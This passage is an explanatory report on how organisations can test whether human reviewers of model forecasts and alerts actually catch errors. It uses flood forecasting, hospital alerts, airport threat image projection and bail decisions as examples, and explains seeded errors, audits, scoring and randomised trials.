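Some critics would put the burden of proof on the organisation. Green proposes that an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. Walter (2023), writing about the draft AI Act, argues that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that the overseers prevent harm in that specific case.

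Walter also complains that the draft did not consider human error in supervision. That criticism is too harsh for the final Act, since Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. But a reminder to check may not be enough, as Skitka's flight simulation showed.

The EDPS suggests that if reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as if it were making the decisions by itself. A flood authority whose forecasters accept almost every forecast would then have to show that the model is safe enough without their review, unless it could show that they catch the errors that matter.

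Walter's rule does not specify what an organisation should do while it has no proof. Major floods are rare, so a flood authority may need years of records to learn whether its forecasters improve on the model, and removing the forecasters in the meantime could lead to deaths. A weaker rule would let the authority keep them but forbid it from counting them as a safeguard until it had evidence.

Suppose a model fails to predict 5 of every 100 floods, and the authority has decided to accept no more than 3. If reviewers catch 60% of the misses, 2 remain and the system is acceptable, but if they catch only 20%, 4 remain, which is too many. Until the authority knows the catch rate, it should assume that reviewers catch none, and either improve the model or add another safeguard, such as an automatic alarm on the river gauge.

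## How to test whether review works

A perfect reviewer and a useless one can agree with a model equally often, so counting agreements, though easy, doesn't show whether review works. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no flood forecasts and gets 2% of them wrong. If one reviewer overrides exactly those 20 forecasts and another overrides 20 at random, both agree with the model 98% of the time. The first corrects every error, while the second, on average, corrects fewer than one and makes almost 20 correct forecasts wrong.

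| Reviewer | Agreement with the model | Catch rate | False-override rate | Wrong forecasts after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the 20 wrong forecasts | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Overrides 20 at random | 98% | 2% | 2% | about 39 |
| Never overrides | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20 |

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that when reviewers pass most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the reviewers may be approving them without really checking. Average review time can also mislead, because a reviewer who averages five minutes per alert may have spent ten seconds on half the alerts and almost ten minutes on the rest.

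Auditors often work from checklists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give example items, such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer knows about automation bias. A hospital could tick both boxes without knowing whether its nurses catch any wrong forecasts. Auditors can instead measure whether overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This costs more and needs people who can run experiments, so Langer and colleagues suggest using it when a checklist leaves the answer unclear. But a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong, because it doesn't measure how many bad outputs overseers catch.

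An organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one, so it should set a pass mark for review before it sees the test results. For example, a flood authority could decide in January that it will stop counting review as a safeguard if reviewers catch fewer than 60% of errors.

### Scoring the forecast before and after review

The easiest test is to save the model's forecast before the reviewer can change it, save the reviewed forecast too, and later score both against what happened. This is how the Hurricane Center can tell whether its forecasters improve on their models.

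For probabilities, staff can use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Take the reviewer who raised a flood forecast from 0.06 to 0.15:

| Outcome | Score of the model's 0.06 | Score of the reviewer's 0.15 | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.8836 | 0.7225 | Better by 0.1611 |
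| No flood | 0.0036 | 0.0225 | Worse by 0.0189 |

If the true chance was 15%, revisions like this improve the score by an average of 0.15 × 0.1611 − 0.85 × 0.0189 = 0.0081. But even a correct revision makes the score worse when there is no flood, which is 85% of the time. The service would need about 240 independent revisions of this kind to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of the average gain, which would take more than four and a half years at one revision a week.

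The Brier score also doesn't measure what people do with the forecast. To measure harm, staff can apply a user's action threshold to both stored forecasts and add up the resulting costs. If that revision leads to closing the road from the earlier example and a flood follows, the review saves 180,000, as much as nine needless closures cost. This measure is closer to the definition of effective review, but a single flood can determine the result for a whole decade.

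Comparing the two stored forecasts misses the effect of the corrections river forecasters make to rainfall data before the model runs. To measure that effect, the service would have to run the model again on the uncorrected data.

### Auditing overrides and acceptances

In an audit, experienced people re-examine a sample of past reviews and judge whether each forecast was sound. The sample needs to include accepted forecasts as well as overrides, even though overrides are easier to audit because they are few and usually come with a written reason. Auditing only the overrides shows how many of them were right, but not how many wrong forecasts the reviewers accepted.

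Suppose reviewers override 40 of 1,000 forecasts. Auditors check all 40 and find that 24 were wrong and 16 were right. They also check a random 240 of the 960 accepted forecasts and find 4 wrong, which suggests about 16 wrong among all 960. The model therefore made about 40 wrong forecasts, and the reviewers' catch rate is 24/40, or 60%. They also overrode 16 of the about 960 correct forecasts, a false-override rate of 1.7%. But the auditors found only 4 missed errors, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

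To avoid hindsight bias, the auditors should see only the information the reviewer had at the time. They shouldn't see the reviewer's decision either. An organisation can test its auditors by having two of them judge some of the same cases separately and counting how often they disagree. Even auditors who agree may share the reviewers' blind spots. If nobody in the service knows that a certain gauge sticks, the auditors will pass every forecast that depends on it.

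An audit should also follow each override to the decision it was meant to change. Kasneci and Kasneci propose replacing the claim that a human is in the loop with "explicit tests of reviewing power", including whether reviewers could alter outcomes. Suppose only 15 of the 24 correct overrides reached the decision-maker in time and changed the decision. The reviewers still caught 60% of the wrong forecasts, but their work led to a better decision in only 15 of 40 cases, or 38%. Training the reviewers would not fix the other nine overrides, which failed at the hand-off to the decision-maker.

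### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong forecast that an organisation inserts to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have long tested security screeners this way. Threat Image Projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners detect objects rather than check forecasts, but like many reviewers, they are looking for something rare.

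A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. A message also appears if the screener fails to respond in time, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The threat image projection (TIP) system added a threat to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' TIP scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's TIP score was associated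 with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. A seeded test can therefore show who is better at the task or whether a team is improving, but it can also overstate how many real errors people would catch.

The number of seeded errors depends on how precise the estimate must be. If p is the expected catch rate and m the margin of error, then for 95% confidence

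n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m².

If reviewers are expected to catch 90% of faulty forecasts, a test needs about 139 faulty forecasts to estimate that rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence (n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²).

| Expected catch rate | Seeded errors for a margin of 5 points | Seeded errors for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 35 |
| 60% | 369 | 93 |

If a hospital seeds an error in one of every 50 alerts, it needs 6,950 alerts to include 139 errors, which takes 61 shifts at 114 alerts a shift. The resulting catch rate is for the whole team. A nurse whose true catch rate is 90% and who has seen only 20 seeded errors could score below 80% by chance, so a manager who disciplined staff based on such scores would often punish them for bad luck.

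Buser and colleagues examined how many projected threats it takes to tell screeners apart. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 threats per screener, depending on the half-year. The number needed rose over the four years as average scores approached the maximum and screeners became harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become more skilful or learned to recognise the stored images.

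Seeded tests can also reveal problems with working conditions. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. A hospital could likewise compare catch rates at the start and end of a shift, or on quiet and busy nights.

### Making seeded errors realistic and safe

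A test that uses seeded errors can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones if the seeded errors look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats. They judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could score well and still miss real threats.

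An organisation can test reviewers by inserting a complete old case instead of altering a live one. Some airports show screeners a stored image of a whole bag with a threat inside. Staff can check the image for realism beforehand, and can also insert images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. A hospital could do the same with the anonymised record of a past patient whose low-risk score proved wrong. It should also include old cases in which a suspicious-looking score was right, to measure how often reviewers override correct scores.

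Floods are harder to fake because a forecaster who can see dry weather outside won't believe a replay of last winter's storm. The service could instead freeze one gauge reading on the reviewer's screen during ordinary rain.

Seeded errors must also occur in realistic proportions. Suppose forecasters catch 95% of errors from stuck gauges but only 40% of errors from bad rainfall forecasts. If 80% of the seeded errors come from stuck gauges and the rest from bad rainfall forecasts, the measured catch rate is 84%. If stuck gauges cause only 30% of real errors, the true rate is about 57%. An operator that knows how often each kind of error occurs can correct for this by weighting the results, but it can't seed failures that nobody has discovered.

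In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned to check directly whether projected threats were realistic by comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on them with their results on real threats. A weather service could similarly compare how often forecasters catch invented errors and errors from its own archive. In another American plan, Maguire and Dunn proposed testing TIP on a machine that raises its own alarms about checked bags. Its screeners had to distinguish false alarms from real threats, much as a nurse does when reviewing alerts.

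The main danger in a live test is that someone acts on the false forecast. The software should therefore show it only on the reviewer's screen, block its release, and keep the real forecast ready to replace it. A supervisor should be able to cancel all tests at once, and testing should stop during an emergency. In a hospital, inventing a patient is safer than showing a false low score for a real one, because a nurse might see that score and not check on the patient.

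Reviewers should know that the organisation seeds errors, though not when. Buser and colleagues mention a further risk, that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. If a nurse questions a low-risk score that isn't a test, the message saying so should also tell the nurse to keep investigating.

Seeding errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. It makes errors less rare, which may help reviewers notice real ones, and it gives reviewers a reason to stay alert. A 90% catch rate during a month of tests may not last after the tests stop.

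### Simulator exercises

Simulators can test situations too dangerous or too rare for live seeding, and they can include the decision-maker. An instructor might give a flood forecaster a wrong forecast near the end of a shift, with other calls waiting, and record whether the forecaster notices the error and whether the road authority then closes the road. This tests whether the forecaster has the time, evidence and authority that Kasneci and Kasneci say a reviewer needs.

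Before the exercise, the organisation has to decide what should happen. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who watches which signals, how they decide and what they can do about a problem. An instructor can compare a team's performance with the completed template, which is not itself evidence of performance. A seminar report by Langer and colleagues suggests measures that would suit such exercises, including the time to resolve a problem, the reviewer's mental workload and how closely people followed the protocol.

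Exercises can also compare display designs. Half the teams might see gauge readings beside the forecast probability, while the other half see only the probability. If the teams with gauge readings catch more errors without making more false overrides, the display has made them better at recognising errors, not just more suspicious of the forecast.

Exercises are expensive, so samples are usually small and the results imprecise. If 9 of 12 teams stop a simulated pipeline, the true rate could be as low as 43% or as high as 95%. Participants also know they are in an exercise and expect trouble. Instructors can reduce this effect by filling most of each session with ordinary forecasts, but with only one wrong forecast per session, a sample of 139 takes 139 sessions. The simulator must also reproduce the alarms that staff see at work, and Enbridge's did not.

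Langer and colleagues note that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. It makes sense to repeat them after a change of model or staff, since either can alter the catch rate.

### When action hides the outcome

Before-and-after scoring uses the outcome to judge who was right, which can mislead when treatment changes that outcome. If an alert correctly predicts a collapse and treatment prevents the collapse, the alert looks false, and a nurse who dismissed it would seem right.

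Suppose 14 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 14 and prevent 10 from deteriorating. The records show 4 deteriorations, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 4% instead of 14%. More effective treatment would make it appear even lower.

The problem doesn't affect every forecast. After closing a road, officials can still check the flood forecast against the river level, but opening a dam's gates changes that level. When a railway stops a train because of a hot bearing, no derailment occurs, but an engineer can take the bearing apart to see whether it was failing.

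### Randomised comparisons

A randomised trial can recover part of the missing evidence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, present a method in which chance determines whether a decision-maker sees the AI's advice on each case. Suppose a hospital does this with 2,000 patients:

| Per 1,000 patients | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown | Difference |
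|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated and deteriorated | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Untreated and stayed well | 860 | 830 | −30 |
| Treated, so outcome without treatment unknown | 100 | 150 | +50 |

Nobody knows how many of the treated patients needed treatment, but random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so about the same number in each would have deteriorated without treatment. If 20 fewer of those patients went untreated when staff saw the alerts, 20 more must have received treatment. By the same reasoning, staff treated 30 more patients who would have stayed well. If a missed case does ten times as much harm as a needless treatment, showing the alerts reduced harm by 20 × 10 − 30 = 170 units, where one unit is the harm from one needless treatment.

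This works only if the alert affects the patient through the treatment decision alone. If nurses also check flagged patients more often, the extra checks may change the outcome. One patient's alert also must not affect decisions about other patients, as it would if a doctor learned from the alerts and began treating everyone differently.

To test review itself, the hospital would send some forecasts directly to doctors and have a reviewer check the others first. Only the review would differ between the two groups, unlike in the Kaiser Permanente evaluation. A third group of doctors, who receive no forecasts, would show whether the hospital needs the model.

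When the law or common sense requires a human to decide every case, no group can follow the model alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial can still establish a range for how well the model alone would have done. In a simplified example, a reviewer and the model disagree about 80 patients. The reviewer leaves 50 of them untreated when the model would have treated them, and 5 of those deteriorate. The reviewer orders treatment for the other 30, whom the model would have left untreated, and nobody knows how many of them needed it.

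On the first 50 patients, the model would have made 45 errors and the reviewer made 5. The outcomes for the other 30 are missing. The best case for the model is that none of them needed treatment, which would mean 30 errors for the reviewer and none for the model. The totals would then be 45 for the model and 35 for the reviewer, so the reviewer made fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes were.

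If a missed case does ten times the harm of a needless treatment, the same data no longer show whether the reviewer or the model does less harm. In the model's best case, none of the 30 patients needed treatment, so the model's errors do 45 units of harm and the reviewer's do 5 × 10 + 30 = 80. The reviewer does less harm only if at least 4 of the 30 needed treatment. A hospital could ask independent doctors to judge those 30 records, which is far less work than auditing every case.

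Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail or release a person without it. In randomly selected hearings, the judge saw a recommendation and a score predicting whether the person would miss court or commit a new crime. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

Showing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to about 75%. The rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly, so the court could have mistaken the higher agreement for progress. Following the recommendation alone would have produced more errors than the judge made, at least for missed court dates and violent crime. Most of the additional errors would have been cash bail imposed on people who would not have offended.

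### When a trial is impossible or wrong

Randomisation is defensible when people don't know whether review helps. It is wrong to leave a patient untreated for the sake of the data when staff have good reason to think the patient has sepsis, or to release forecasts unchecked when staff know a gauge has failed. A hospital can make the trial safer by sending patients with a forecast risk above 20% straight to a doctor and randomising review only for those between 5% and 20%. It should also agree in advance which results would stop the trial early.

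Trials also have to be large. A trial needs about 4,700 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 15% to 13%. A hospital with 760 alerts a year, the average in Kaiser Permanente's programme, would need more than 12 years to reach that size, so it would have to run the trial with other hospitals. A flood service can't realistically run a trial that measures deaths, because each forecast covers a whole town and serious floods are rare.

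Delaying action is another way to see an outcome. If a patient can safely wait, a doctor can repeat a blood test after 30 minutes and treat only if the result is worse. This gives the hospital better evidence about the alert. The hospital can also run a new model for a few months without showing doctors its alerts, which delays nobody's care. But doctors will still treat patients they are worried about, so the hospital won't see what would have happened to those patients without treatment.

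An outside comparison may be the only option left. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe earlier studies that compared cases just above and below an algorithm's threshold, or that used the gradual introduction of a system. If the threshold is 8%, patients with a predicted risk of 8.1% trigger an alert and patients at 7.9% don't, though they are almost equally ill. A difference in their outcomes is therefore probably due to the alert and the response to it. The comparison provides little evidence about patients at 40%, and it can't separate the reviewer's contribution from the doctor's.

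Other studies compare decision-makers who treat at different rates. If a rota assigns patients to doctors more or less at random, researchers can look at a doctor who treats few flagged patients and see what happens, without treatment, to many patients whom a colleague would have treated. The comparison fails if the sickest patients go to the most experienced doctor.

### The minimum an operator should record

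For each forecast, an operator should record the model's version, inputs and original output, and whether anyone reviewed the forecast. If someone did, the record should include when they opened and closed the case, the forecast after review and a one-line reason for their decision. For all forecasts, it should also include when the decision-maker received the forecast, what they did and when, and what happened afterwards. The operator should note whether the action could have changed the outcome, so that later staff don't count a prevented collapse as a false alarm.

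These records, with some seeded errors and audits, provide the basic measures:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Error and harm before and after review | Score both stored forecasts on the same cases | Review adds nothing or makes forecasts worse |
| Catch rate | Seeded errors and a random audit of accepted forecasts | Reviewers can't recognise errors, or aren't looking |
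| False-override rate | Outcomes or a blind audit of overridden forecasts | Reviewers trust weak evidence against the model |
| Missed unflagged cases | A random sample of cases below the alert threshold | The threshold is too high, or the model has a blind spot |
| Review time, including the shortest tenth of reviews | Opening and closing times | Reviewers are signing without reading |
| Delay to action | Time from the model's forecast to the decision-maker's action | Queues or hand-offs use up the warning time |
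| Share of correct overrides that changed the decision | Follow each override to the action taken | Reviewers lack influence |

In a perspective article, Kasneci and Kasneci propose review time, detection of seeded errors, and override and escalation rates as indicators of whether oversight is real. They don't test whether these indicators predict less harm. An operator that tracked only these figures could fail to notice that its reviewers, though alert and busy, make their corrections too late.

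A small operator may not be able to run seeded tests or a trial at first. It should begin by saving every forecast before review, because if the software replaces the model's forecast with the reviewer's, the original may be impossible to reconstruct later.
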